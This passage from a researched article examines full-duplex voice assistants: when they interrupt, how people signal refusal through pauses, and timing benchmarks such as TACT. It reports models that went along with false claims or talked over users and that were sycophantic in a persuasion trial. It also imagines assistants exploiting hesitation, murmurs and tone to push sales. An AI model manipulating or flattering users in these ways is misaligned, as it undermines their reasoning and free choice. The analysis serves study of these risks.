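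Finally, the researchers stopped the monologue after the key utterance, left ten seconds of silence, and had another language model judge the replies. Moshi's replies to direct questions were relevant 74 per cent of the time and PersonaPlex's 82 per cent. But only 14 per cent of Moshi's replies and 15 per cent of PersonaPlex's challenged false claims when the speaker made them. In response to dangers, 4 per cent of Moshi's replies and 7 per cent of PersonaPlex's contained a warning or a safer alternative. Most of the other replies carried on with the topic, and some went along with the false claim. When the speaker was searching for a word, only 36 per cent of PersonaPlex's replies supplied one, although its more frequent interruptions in those cases had looked helpful.

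If PersonaPlex's mid-monologue replies were no better than these, it would have warned the speaker about roughly one danger in a hundred (16 per cent times 7 per cent).

The false-claim result is easier to excuse than the danger result. The speaker cited an authority for each claim, and people let plenty of errors pass too. The researchers didn't play the monologues to human listeners, so nobody knows how many would have objected. It's harder to excuse saying nothing useful during ten seconds of silence after someone announces that they are about to do something dangerous. Both models share a 2024 design, though, and larger ones may do much better.

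### Do commercial models do better?

Three commercial models gave more useful responses than Moshi and PersonaPlex, but rarely gave them in time. *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) included 50 cases in which a spoken story, sometimes with video, gradually revealed a risk. GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime each responded within the right period in about 20 per cent of cases. The best of the seven models that took in both sound and video, MiniCPM-o 4.5, did so in 24.8 per cent. When the three commercial models did respond, 54 to 61 per cent of their responses had suitable content.

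On a different task, Chen and colleagues told the models beforehand to watch for mistakes while someone carried out a procedure on video. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and the Qwen model responded on time in all 164 cases. The instruction may explain why they did better than with the spoken risks, but so may the change from speech to video, because the researchers didn't test the spoken risks with an instruction. About a third of GPT-Realtime-2.1's responses on the video task and half of Qwen's had the wrong content.

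The perfect scores are also surprising because Thinking Machines said in May that commercial voice services couldn't choose to speak in response to something they saw, and that they stayed silent or answered wrongly when it tested this. The difference may be because GPT-Realtime-2.1 is newer than the version the company tested, or because the period that counted as "on time" was generous.

Thinking Machines built two more tests of speech that the user has requested. In TimeSpeak, the user asks the model to speak at particular times, for example to remind them to breathe in and out every four seconds. In CueSpeak, the user asks the model to respond to something in their own speech, for example to supply the right word whenever they slip into another language. The company wrote the CueSpeak examples so that a model can't get full marks without talking at the same time as the user. Each example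 has one expected response and one time window for it, and a language model grades the response as correct only if both the meaning and the timing are right.

That's a sensible way to score the clafoutis lesson, because a correction that comes ten seconds late is useless. But a test with one expected response per example gives little information about how often the model interrupts when it shouldn't. Both tests are internal to the company, and neither covers the burning pan example, where nobody has told the model what to listen for.

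*FLEXI* introduced tests of emergencies, in which Ge and colleagues found that Freeze-Omni interrupted 53.5 per cent of the time and Moshi 39 per cent, while Gemini and VITA-1.5 never did. But when the content of the responses was scored from 0 to 5 for recognising the emergency, Gemini scored 2.19, Freeze-Omni 1.84 and Moshi 0.81. The researchers attributed the open models' higher interruption rates to faulty turn-taking. In more recent tests by Dong and colleagues, Moshi interrupted on 67.5 per cent of the occasions that called for it, but none of those interruptions did what was needed. A benchmark that rewarded interrupting during emergencies without checking the words would rank Gemini below Moshi and Freeze-Omni, although Gemini recognised the emergencies better than either.

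### How people react when a machine interrupts

A machine that interrupts more like a person isn't necessarily more welcome. In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) showed 80 people videos of a voice agent interrupting somebody playing Tetris to ask a question. One version of the agent copied how people had interrupted in earlier experiments. It waited for a quiet moment in the game, spoke faster when the situation was urgent, reworded its questions and sometimes began with "excuse me". The other used fixed wording and a fixed delay, and the researchers made sure it spoke at bad moments.

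Contrary to the study's hypothesis, viewers rated the human-like agent as a poorer conversational partner and its interruptions as less appropriate, and they didn't judge its timing to be better. In their comments, they described it as less consistent and less socially appropriate. The agent changed so many things at once that it's hard to say which one put people off, though a curt "Got any pets?" in the middle of a game may have contributed. The viewers were also watching someone else be interrupted, with questions unrelated to the game. A player interrupted about something urgent might have been more forgiving.

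In the *RESPOND* pilot (Lee, Andrist and colleagues, 2026), an agent interrupted six people, each of whom had a slider that set how readily it took the floor. They described high settings as "too pushy" or "constantly jumping in", and badly timed interruptions made them trust the agent less. Half settled near 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Six people from the researchers' own lab community are too small and narrow a sample to show what the public wants, but "pushy" is the closest any of these studies comes to a finding about perceived dominance.

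People may act on advice they would rather not have received. Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, had people order food from a voice agent that gave no feedback on their choices, gave it on request, or gave it without being asked. People found unrequested feedback less appropriate than no feedback. Yet with either kind of feedback, they found the agent more persuasive than with none, and they more often listened to the menu again and changed their orders. They took longer to decide after unrequested feedback than after feedback they had requested.

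The researchers see this as a way to encourage reflection, and it may do that for a hasty order. But the same result means that a user's annoyance doesn't protect them from bad advice. The feedback was "unasked" only in that nobody requested it. The agent didn't necessarily cut anyone off mid-sentence.

Researchers have largely not measured how an interruption affects an unfinished thought. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people talked to a robot for seven minutes, then marked the moments when they felt it "did not let them speak". Researchers could start by doing the same with a full-duplex assistant, then checking whether each person ever went back and finished the interrupted sentence.

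### Should an assistant interrupt without being asked?

The case for interrupting is strongest when waiting could cause harm. Suppose the cook says, "I'll throw some water on it and then open a window." At 2.5 words a second, the cook reaches "it" after 2.4 seconds, and the danger is clear. An assistant that waits for the end of the sentence and half a second of silence can't start its warning until 4.9 seconds. The cook could easily have thrown the water in those extra 2.5 seconds.

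Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about teaching. A student who believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun may spend the next minute building an explanation on that mistake. A tutor who waits for the student to finish then has to correct the whole explanation.

But interrupting also takes the floor from the person the assistant is meant to serve. The listeners in Schegloff and colleagues' recordings usually let speakers correct themselves, and an assistant that interrupts at the first error takes away that chance. The student might have been about to say, "No, wait, that can't be right, because Australia has summer in December," and would probably have learned more from working it out. Users can talk over the assistant in return, but that doesn't help if they have already forgotten what they were going to say.

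False alarms make the objection stronger, because dangerous remarks are rare. A much better model than any of these might warn about nine dangers in ten and wrongly interrupt only one harmless sentence in a hundred. If one sentence in a thousand describes a real danger, that model would still give about 100 pointless warnings and only nine good ones in 10,000 sentences, and most people would switch the feature off.

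The case for interrupting therefore depends on how much harm a short wait would do and how reliably the model can recognise that harm. A fire justifies quite a few false alarms, particularly if each is only a word or two, but a wrong fact rarely does, because the assistant can usually wait until the end of the sentence, when any listener may speak. Even then, asking "Nearest the sun?" would point to the problem and leave the student to fix it.

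In tutoring, getting permission in advance answers most of the objection to interrupting, because a student who has asked for corrections has agreed to be interrupted. Advance permission can't settle when the AI should interrupt to warn of danger, because people who need a warning may not know to ask for it. The cook thought to ask for help with French, but wouldn't need a warning about putting water on burning oil if they knew enough to request one.

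## Do users keep the pauses in which they refuse or reconsider?

Suppose the cook asks a voice assistant to plan a week of meals. It answers, "The paid plan does that automatically for nine pounds a month. Shall I switch it on?" The cook says nothing for 0.8 seconds. The cook may be working out the cost, or may have decided against the plan and be looking for a polite way to say so. An assistant that can speak at any moment could use the silence to add that the first month is free, or it could keep waiting.

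### How people say no

In a 1984 study of how people respond to each other's opinions, Anita Pomerantz found that they tend to agree at once and in plain words, but to disagree late and in a weakened form, often after a silence or a "well". People respond to invitations and offers in a similar way. In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) describe the usual parts of a refusal as a delay, a word such as "well" or "uh", something kind, and a reason. The reason generally presents the person as unable to accept rather than unwilling.

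In a much-quoted phone call, Rose invites Bea round for coffee. Bea breathes out and says, "Well that's awfully sweet of you." She says she doesn't think she can make it, because she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone. Rose can tell that Bea has refused, though Bea hasn't said "no".

Analysts had based the claim that refusals come late mostly on single examples like this one. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) tested it on 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals in recorded phone calls. The most common gap before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals. Their timing differed only among the slowest replies. The table shows the number of replies of each kind and how many began after about 0.7 seconds, calculated from the published percentages.

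| Reply | Example | Total | Began after 0.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | "Okay" | 87 | 2 |
| Qualified acceptance | "Yes, as far as I know" | 36 | 9 |
| Refusal | "Well, I don't think I can" | 72 | 18 |

Of the 29 late replies, 18 (about 62 per cent) were refusals, compared with 37 per cent of all replies. Kendrick and Torreira write at one point that very late replies are refusals "with very few exceptions", which overstates their result, since 11 of the 29 were acceptances. But nine of those 11 came with a condition or an audible lack of enthusiasm, so a plain yes after 0.7 seconds was very rare. Most refusals weren't late, however, so an assistant that assumed a quick reply meant yes would often be wrong.

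Much of the delay in a refusal comes after the person has started to respond. In Kendrick and Torreira's study, nearly half of the refusals began with an audible breath, compared with about one in six acceptances. About 29 per cent of refusals and 5 per cent of acceptances began with "well", and 78 per cent of the replies that began with "well" were refusals. Kendrick and Torreira also measured the gap up to the first word after any breath, "um" or "well", and the most common gap was about 0.6 seconds for refusals and 0.3 seconds for acceptances.

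This is a problem for a system that uses silence to detect the end of a turn. In one of the calls, Bel offers to help Anne with a dinner and asks if she needs any last-minute things. Anne is silent for almost 0.9 seconds, says "Uhm", pauses for another 0.9 seconds, and then says, "no I don't think so." A detector with a 300-millisecond threshold would have ended her turn after "Uhm", and the assistant could have been talking again before she said "no".

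### Refusing without the word "no"

Kitzinger and Frith wrote about date-rape prevention programmes that teach young women to "just say no", clearly and without giving a reason. They ran focus groups with 58 female school and university students, who said that a bare "no" felt rude, arrogant or foolish. The women preferred to say that they weren't ready yet, or that they liked the man but weren't interested. Kitzinger and Frith argue that these are ordinary refusals, of a kind that men understand perfectly well in the rest of their lives. If a man claims not to have understood one because the woman never said "no", her wording is therefore not at fault.

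They had no recordings of people refusing sex, so they inferred what men understand from research on other kinds of conversation. O'Byrne et al. (2006) later tested that inference in two focus groups with young men, and the results supported it.

People can even hear a "yes" as a refusal. In another call that Kitzinger and Frith discuss, someone asks, "Will you call him tonight for me?" The other person says "Yeah" without much enthusiasm, and after a very short pause the first speaker says "Please", as if the answer had been no.

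The stakes are far lower when a voice assistant sells a meal plan, but the same argument about responsibility applies. If the cook says, "Well, it sounds handy, but I've got a lot of subscriptions," an assistant that keeps selling until it hears "no" is demanding a directness that people don't normally demand of each other. Telling users to be more direct would make them responsible for a problem the assistant should solve. Users may be blunter with a machine, because they needn't worry about hurting its feelings. Even between people, 18 of the 72 refusals that Kendrick and Torreira counted contained an explicit "no" or an equivalent with nothing to soften it.

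### What listeners make of a gap

In Kendrick and Torreira's calls, gaps of more than 0.3 seconds made a hedged reply more likely, but refusals outnumbered acceptances only after about 0.7 seconds. Kitzinger and Frith put the gap that suggests a refusal at 0.2 seconds, a figure they took from the linguist Stephen Levinson. That can't be right as a general rule, because 0.2 seconds is about the normal gap between speakers.

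Part of the disagreement may come from how analysts timed the gaps. Conversation analysts usually count under their breath at the pace of the talk, but Kendrick and Torreira measured the gaps by computer. Their measurements were consistently longer than those of Gail Jefferson, who transcribed many of the same calls. By their formula, a gap that Jefferson wrote down as 0.2 seconds lasted nearly 0.4 seconds. A developer who took a threshold from the older literature and programmed it in milliseconds would therefore set it too low.

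An experiment by Roberts and Francis, which Kendrick and Torreira discuss, also points to 0.7 seconds. Listeners heard someone agree to a request after a gap of 0.2 to 1.2 seconds and rated how willing that person was. The ratings showed no reliable change up to 0.7 seconds, then dropped between 0.7 and 0.8.

Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, tested which answer listeners expect before they hear it. They took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from recorded Dutch phone calls and added either *ja* ("yes") or *nee* ("no") after a pause of 0.3 or 1 second. Electrodes on the scalps of 32 listeners recorded the N400, a brain signal that is larger when a word fits less well with what came before.

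After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes", so listeners had been expecting a yes. After the long gap there was no such difference. "Yes" did not become the surprising answer, though the researchers had thought it might. A second of silence seems to have removed the expectation of a yes without creating an expectation of a no.

The evidence is modest. The gap had a statistically significant effect in the part of the signal that the researchers had chosen beforehand (p = 0.032), but only a marginal one over the full second after the answer began (p = 0.1). The participants were also listening to other people's calls, and might have reacted more strongly to an answer meant for them. Still, the result fits counts from real calls, where more than a third of late replies were acceptances of some kind. An assistant shouldn't treat a long silence as either consent or refusal.

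The meaning of a gap also depends on who is talking, as *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* found. The paper also notes that people enjoy conversations with shorter gaps more and feel closer to the other person, which gives developers a reason to close gaps. A company that trains its assistant on how pleasant users find the conversation could end up removing silences in which some of them would have refused.

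### An offer followed by 0.8 seconds of silence

Suppose the cook is about to refuse and would start speaking one second after the assistant's question: "Well, it sounds handy, but I've got a lot of subscriptions."

The first assistant starts speaking 0.8 seconds into the silence, saying, "I can make the first month free, and you can cancel any time." At 2.5 words a second, this takes 5.2 seconds. The cook says "Well" 0.2 seconds after the assistant starts, and must then either talk over it or stop. Even the quickest commercial system that Dong and colleagues tested took a median of 1.6 seconds to stop when interrupted, so a cook who kept talking would say about the first four words of the refusal over the assistant's voice.

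If the cook lets the assistant keep talking, the assistant finishes at six seconds. The cook never got to refuse the first offer and now needs a different reason to refuse the second, because "You can cancel any time" partly answers the worry about subscriptions. If the cook then accepts, a transcript would show an offer, a better offer and a "yes", with at most a stray "Well" to suggest that the cook had been about to decline.

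The second assistant waits and hears the whole refusal, which begins at one second. If the cook was going to accept, waiting does almost no harm. If the cook is still silent after several seconds, the assistant can ask whether they heard the question.

People improve their offers during silences too. In one call that Kitzinger and Frith quote, a host says, "Well you can both stay," hears nothing for 0.4 seconds, and adds that there's plenty of room. The host has guessed what might be stopping the guests and removed it. An assistant could help the cook in the same way, since someone hesitating over nine pounds may be glad to hear about a free month. But the host is offering a bed, whereas the assistant's owner earns money if the cook gives in. The assistant can also improve its offer every time any customer hesitates, without the embarrassment that might make a person hold back.

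The assistant could instead use the silence to make refusing easier. In an example from Pomerantz, one person asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds without an answer, the same person says, "Nothing special?" The other person can now agree by saying "No." For the meal plan, the assistant could similarly ask, "Or shall I leave things as they are?" The assistant's wording when it breaks a silence therefore matters as well as its timing.

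Conversations between people suggest that users would refuse less often if the AI made a better offer before they answered, but the tests of full-duplex AI from 2025 and 2026 don't include a case where the AI makes an offer and the user hesitates. In the closest test, Peng and colleagues found that PersonaPlex usually started talking when the user fell silent, but those silences came in the middle of the user's monologue. A model might wait longer after asking a question, because its training conversations contain many questions followed by another speaker's answer.

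Turn-based systems may protect this pause better. After asking a question, such a system normally waits until the user speaks, unless the developer has added a reminder for silent users. A full-duplex model has to keep predicting silence to stay quiet. But the full-duplex model can do better when the cook pauses after "Well", since the turn-based system may then decide that the cook has finished.

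The example is plausible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* suggests using the model for phone calls, including customer support, and says it handles silence without interrupting. Businesses can also set an agent's pace and conversational style in the prompt. A business could use this to give callers more time, or to try to make the agent offer a discount every time they hesitate.

### Does a longer pause lead to better thinking?

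The best-known evidence comes from classrooms. In 1974, the science educator Mary Budd Rowe reported that teachers typically waited only about a second for a pupil to begin answering a question, and about as long after the pupil stopped talking before they reacted or moved on. When teachers learned to extend these pauses to three seconds or more, pupils gave longer answers, left fewer questions unanswered and asked more questions of their own.

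The second pause is more relevant to voice AI. A pupil who has stopped talking may still be thinking, and a teacher who waits gives them time to add a reason or withdraw the answer, much as the cook added "No, sorry, Saturday." A system that replies after 300 milliseconds of silence leaves less time than the teachers Rowe considered too quick.

Later tests gave mixed results. In a 1987 review, Kenneth Tobin found that pauses of more than three seconds were generally associated with better discussion and, in some studies, higher achievement. But teachers who wait longer also tend to ask fewer and better questions, so the silence may not be the only cause. In experiments published in 1994, Orpha Duell didn't find that longer waits improved what university students learned. Silence seems to help some people with some questions, but none of this research measured whether it makes people more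 willing to refuse something they don't want.

Experiments on distraction are more relevant to that question. In 1976, Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a persuasive message while noting where an X flashed on a screen. More frequent flashes left students less attention for thinking about the message. Distraction made them agree more with weak arguments, apparently because they came up with fewer objections, and less with strong ones, apparently because they had fewer favourable thoughts.

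If this carries over, an assistant that keeps talking while the cook is trying to think would make a bad meal plan easier to sell and a good one harder. The danger would be greatest when the cook would reject the offer after a few seconds of thought, which is also when the seller has the most to gain from preventing that thought.

The comparison is imperfect because the flashing Xs were unrelated to the message. An assistant that speaks during a pause distracts the user with more of the same message, which might contain a useful fact or a better argument. The cook also has to prepare a reply while listening, which the students didn't have to do.

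Preparing a reply while listening is demanding even in ordinary conversation. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, finding a word and preparing to say it takes at least 0.6 seconds, and preparing a whole sentence from scratch takes well over a second. People can answer within 0.2 seconds only by starting to prepare while the other person is still talking. The article calls this "a cognitively intensive form of double-tasking", partly because listening and speaking use some of the same pathways in the brain.

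By that measure, 0.8 seconds is not a long time for the cook to produce a polite refusal with a reason. If the assistant adds a new offer, the cook has to listen to it while remembering the old answer and deciding whether it still applies. Nobody has shown how often people lose track of their answer this way, but it seems a likely way for a refusal to turn into reluctant acceptance.

### Does full-duplex AI wait?

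OpenAI says in its launch post for GPT-Live that ChatGPT Voice now waits when a user takes a moment to think, and stays quiet if the user asks it to. People who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and with Advanced Voice Mode, which relied on a silence detector, strongly preferred GPT-Live. The comparison covered turn-taking and interruptions. This is evidence against the worry that full duplex takes away people's pauses. However, OpenAI doesn't say how long GPT-Live waits or how often it fails to, and such short conversations may not include anything the user wants to refuse.

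Whether users keep these pauses is hard to measure properly because the right length of silence depends on what the speaker is doing. Most benchmarks pass a model if it replies within a fixed window after a complete sentence and fail it otherwise, even where a person would have said nothing. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026) introduces an alternative called TACT, which contains 9,728 episodes, mostly from recordings of people talking in pairs. At least three people judged what the speaker wanted in each episode.

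The study sorted the episodes into six kinds. For each kind, the table gives an invented example, the share of cases in which the judges would accept no reply at all, and the median time at which those who replied began. Some of the medians are calculated from the published curves.

| What the speaker is doing | Example | No reply is acceptable | Median start of a human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an immediate answer | "What time do they close?" | 5% | 0.35 seconds after the turn |
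| Asking something that needs thought | "Should I take the job?" | 40% | 1.9 seconds after |
| Asking a rhetorical question | "Who has time to cook like this?" | 85% | 2.6 seconds after |
| Keeping the floor | "So the thing is," | 90% | 3.0 seconds after |
| Inviting a murmur or a helpful word | "It was with that actor, you know," | 45% | 0.15 seconds before the end |
| Abandoning the sentence | "I was going to, oh, well" | 50% | 2.6 seconds after |

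The scoring compares a model's timing with this human pattern at every moment from two seconds before the end of the turn until five seconds after it. In simplified form, the penalty at time *t* is

> w(t) × (P(t) − S(t))²

where P(t) is the share of people who would have started replying by then, and S(t) is 1 if the model has started and 0 if it hasn't. The weight w(t) is larger at the times when people usually reply to that kind of turn. Adding up the penalties gives a total, which the researchers convert into a score where higher is better.

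For example, people replied within one second to 12 per cent of questions that needed thought. A model that has started replying by then gets a penalty of (0.12 − 1)², or 0.77, before weighting, while one that is still silent gets 0.12², or 0.01. When asked for an immediate answer, people replied within a second 78 per cent of the time, so the penalties are 0.05 for having started and 0.61 for staying silent. The same behaviour can therefore be right or wrong, depending on what the speaker wanted. If the judges disagree about that, the method blends the reply-time patterns.

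The best of the 11 systems, GPT-Realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. In pauses of at least 0.6 seconds within a speaker's turn, the seven open models scored between 0.21 and 0.40 and the four commercial configurations between 0.44 and 0.52. A program that never spoke scored only 0.18 overall, but its 0.42 on these pauses was higher than any open model's score, which shows how poorly those models handled a speaker who had more to say.

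Moshi replied within a second to at least 95 per cent of the questions that needed thought, the more cautious models to between 62 and 76 per cent, and people to 12 per cent. This gap is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because people are slow to answer "Should I take the job?" partly because they have to think, and a machine may have a sensible answer sooner. The rhetorical questions are a better test. People left 74 per cent unanswered, the best commercial system 24 per cent, and the open models fewer than 4 per cent. Someone who mutters "Do I really need this?" over a meal plan will probably get an answer, when they might have preferred to work it out themselves.

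The systems also failed to come in early when they should have. When a speaker invited a murmur or a helpful word, people who responded did so before the end of the turn 63 per cent of the time. PersonaPlex did so 14 per cent of the time, and the other systems less than 6 per cent. So developers can't fix these systems just by making them slower to respond.

The scoring method affects which product ranks highest. Under fixed windows, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranked first at its lowest thinking setting, with a median response time of 0.31 seconds. At a high thinking setting, it took 0.74 seconds and ranked seventh. Under TACT, the high setting ranked second and the low setting third. Across 88 combinations of system and condition, TACT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgements (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.46 for fixed windows. A developer who relies on the older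 fixed-window tests is therefore likely to shorten pauses that users would rather keep.

TACT's categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Shamsaie and Modarressi's curve for immediate answers implies that about 92 per cent of people would have replied within a second, but they observed 78 per cent, probably because some of those episodes were ambiguous. They fitted the curves only to English conversations and didn't test GPT-Live or the Thinking Machines model. TACT has no category for a listener who is about to refuse.

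### People who need longer

A fixed silence threshold is hardest on people whose speech contains long silences. Someone who stutters may block on a sound for a second or more in the middle of a word, and a silence detector can't distinguish that from the end of a sentence. In 2023, Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter and found that they wanted to use speech recognition, but it frequently cut them off or misunderstood them. The researchers then collected voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter and used them to adjust an existing system, which then cut speakers off 79 per cent less often. This shows that much of the problem came from settings the developer could change, but the system was turn-based, so the result doesn't show how a full-duplex model would treat a block.

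TACT has a less favourable result for second-language speakers than Speak's report on its language learners, though for different models. The best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, a gap of about 15 per cent of its overall score, mainly because of its timing. People did almost equally well with every group. Many speakers of Indian English have spoken it all their lives, so the gap reflects accent and conversational habits more than fluency. The gap between age groups was 0.05, but Shamsaie and Modarressi don't say whether the system did worse with older speakers.

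Differences in pace also make silences harder to interpret. Suppose someone who stutters, or who is translating in their head, typically starts 0.6 seconds later than other people. Their "yes" would come after 0.85 seconds instead of 0.25, and an assistant that had learned from Kendrick and Torreira's calls would mistake the delay for reluctance. If it responded to reluctance with better offers, it would interrupt this person's acceptances as well as their refusals, and do so more often than with people who answer faster. Speakers of some languages could have a milder version of the same problem. In the ten-language study, Danish speakers took nearly half a second on average to answer yes-or-no questions.

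People get round this by learning each other's habits. TACT tests whether models can do the same by giving them a profile of each speaker, drawn from about 15 minutes of conversation on average, that includes how long the person tends to pause. In 38 per cent of episodes, the speaker's intention was unclear from the conversation alone, and the profile made it clear in more than half of those.

The models made almost no use of the profiles. Shamsaie and Modarressi swapped the profiles of people with opposite habits and measured how much the timing of replies changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different timing). Human timing shifted by 0.23, but no model's shifted by more than 0.024. Some models may have had little chance to use the profiles. Moshi, for instance, received the profile through the text stream that normally carries its own words. A direct request such as "Give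 me longer to answer" might work better, and OpenAI says GPT-Live will stay quiet when asked. But a person who stutters would have to finish the request before the assistant interrupted.

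## Does talk without clear turns make people easier to manipulate?

An assistant that improves its offer whenever a customer hesitates could be helping them decide, or it could be exploiting their hesitation before they have finished thinking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that impairs a person's reasoning and decision-making. In rational persuasion, by contrast, the persuader's goals are open and the evidence persuades only if it holds up to the person's own scrutiny.

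If the assistant says the nine-pound meal plan "would have saved you an hour last week", it is persuading with reasons, provided the claim is true and the cook has time to weigh it. Asking "Shall I switch it on?" just as a pan boils over is manipulation if the seller designed the assistant to pick moments when the cook can't think. Emotional reliance is a separate problem. The cook might come to need the evening chat, and feel upset without it, even if the assistant never tried to change their mind. Such reliance may well make people easier to manipulate later.

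The boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence isn't sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness, and adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often accept testimony without deliberating, as when the cook takes the assistant's word that a shop closes at six, which nobody would call manipulation. Manipulation may not have to be hidden either, since a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in.

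A trial in which an AI changes people's minds shows manipulation only if it also shows that the change didn't depend on how good the AI's reasons were.

### Reacting to a hesitation

Suppose the assistant is saying, "The paid plan is nine pounds a month, and it does the shopping list, the recipes and the reminders." The sentence takes 7.6 seconds, and the cook draws a sharp breath at "pounds", 2.4 seconds in. Unlike a turn-based model, a full-duplex model receives the sound of the breath while it is still talking. It could change the rest of the sentence to "a month, but the first one's free", answering an objection the cook has not yet put into words.

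To do this, the model has to detect the breath, connect it with the price and not the hot pan, and change the sentence to make a "yes" more likely. A full-duplex channel makes the first step possible, but published tests show little evidence that models can do the other two. In Dong and colleagues' tests, models that kept talking through a "Yeah. Yeah." or a puzzled "Hmm?" adjusted their answer only about one time in twenty. Shamsaie and Modarressi's models made almost no use of information about a speaker's habits. Models respond much better to plain requests, so a full-duplex seller today is more likely to react to "that's too expensive" than to a breath, and a turn-based seller can also react to those words.

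If a company trained a model on thousands of sales calls and rewarded whatever came before a purchase, the model might learn to use hesitation without anyone intending it.

### Murmurs that sound like understanding

OpenAI says that GPT-Live uses phrases such as "mhmm" and "got it" so that people know it is following along. Speakers reasonably take "uh huh" from another person as a sign that they are making sense, but a model can make the same sound without understanding them. This could lead someone to reveal more than they meant to, or to skip a check. The sound could also pass for agreement after a false statement, and the models that Peng and colleagues tested rarely challenged false claims.

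A device can seem like a better listener without having any access to what people say. In *Alexa as an Active Listener*, Cho, Motalebi and colleagues (2022) left 40 people alone with an Amazon smart speaker that asked them four questions about their work and personal lives. For half of them, the speaker also said things like "hm", "yeah" and "go on" after preset pauses of 7 to 50 seconds. The researchers scripted these responses in advance because smart speakers were turn-based and too slow to respond during long answers. To protect privacy, they also gave the program no access to what people said. People who heard the responses rated the device a better listener than those who didn't, at 3.91 against 2.56 on a ten-point scale. One of them said it had responded "like it was a real person".

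The murmurs had less effect on what people disclosed. They did not measurably change how long people spoke, how many words they used or how much emotional support they felt. Negative emotional words rose from 0.40 to 0.70 per cent of the total, which is about two extra words in an average session of 672 words. A direct comparison found no reliable difference in positive words. The increase mentioned in the paper's abstract appears only in an analysis of an indirect effect, through how well people thought the device was listening. With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and one clear result among several tests may be due to chance. The murmurs also annoyed people, who rated their irritation at 3.70 with them and 2.25 without.

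Later systems choose their murmurs more carefully. In *TalkTive*, Ding, Kang and colleagues (2022) built an agent that predicts when to murmur and what to say during cognitive assessments. The 36 older adults in the study preferred prompts such as "please keep going" to "hmm". *A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes a robot that chooses its murmurs based on the sentiment of what a person is saying, to get them to disclose more. Lee and colleagues trained their *RESPOND* agent on recorded conversations labelled with the share of time each listener spent murmuring, so a designer can make it murmur more often by changing a setting, without retraining the model.

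Developers can therefore control how attentive a machine sounds. Cho and colleagues show that people can feel listened to even when the machine processes nothing they say. The study didn't test whether people who feel listened to then accept worse advice.

### A voice that suits the listener

The most striking results concern tone of voice. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic female voices in Mandarin on 36 people. In a question-answering task, an authoritative tone raised the share of listeners who chose false information from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent. In a shopping task, the same kind of tone raised the share who chose the promoted option from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent. Listeners often didn't notice that the voice was influencing them.

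This comes closer to manipulation than most of the evidence, because an authoritative tone is not a reason to believe a claim. But effects this large in only 36 people need to be confirmed by further studies, and someone who knows nothing about a subject may have little besides tone to judge by. Friendly and emotional voices often worked best at moderate intensity, and an exaggerated urgent voice could provoke resistance.

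Other features of a voice seem to matter less. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt but had either a male or a female voice. The voice's gender made no difference overall, although female voices did worse when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes.

Zhang and colleagues fixed their voices in advance, so any program that reads text aloud could use them. A full-duplex model could go further by slowing down as the cook slows down, or softening its tone when the cook sounds annoyed. OpenAI says users can ask GPT-Live to speak more slowly, so the model has some control over pace. But neither voice experiment tested a model that matches a user's tone and pace unasked to win them over.

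### Keeping the floor

Holding the floor takes the least skill, because the model only has to start talking before the user does or keep talking after the user tries to speak. Some models already do this by accident when they stop too slowly or talk during the user's pauses.

If the assistant keeps talking through the moment when the cook would have thought of an objection, older experiments on distraction suggest that a weak argument would be more persuasive than it should be. This might also fail, because people dislike pushy agents. But Dubiel and colleagues' food-ordering study showed that dislike doesn't fully protect people from persuasion, and the effect of an assistant not giving them a turn to speak is still a guess.

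### What happens when an AI argues aloud

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest detailed trial of spoken AI persuasion. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked about it with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the AI to hold one of the two positions or gave it none, and never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the AI. Everyone then answered the question again.

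The table gives the average shift compared with the control group. It also shows how often the AI introduced new evidence, how often it addressed the reason the person had given, and how often it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or softened its disagreement until their opinion went unchallenged.

| Position given to the AI | Shift in opinion | New evidence | Dealt with the person's reason | Sycophantic |
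|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% | 98% |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% | 87% |

The AI was most effective when it offered evidence and engaged with what people had said, which looks more like reasoned persuasion than manipulation. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by only 24.5 per cent of those who disagreed, and it changed the subject more often. People rated it about equally persuasive whichever position it took, so their ratings were a poor measure of how much it had changed their views.

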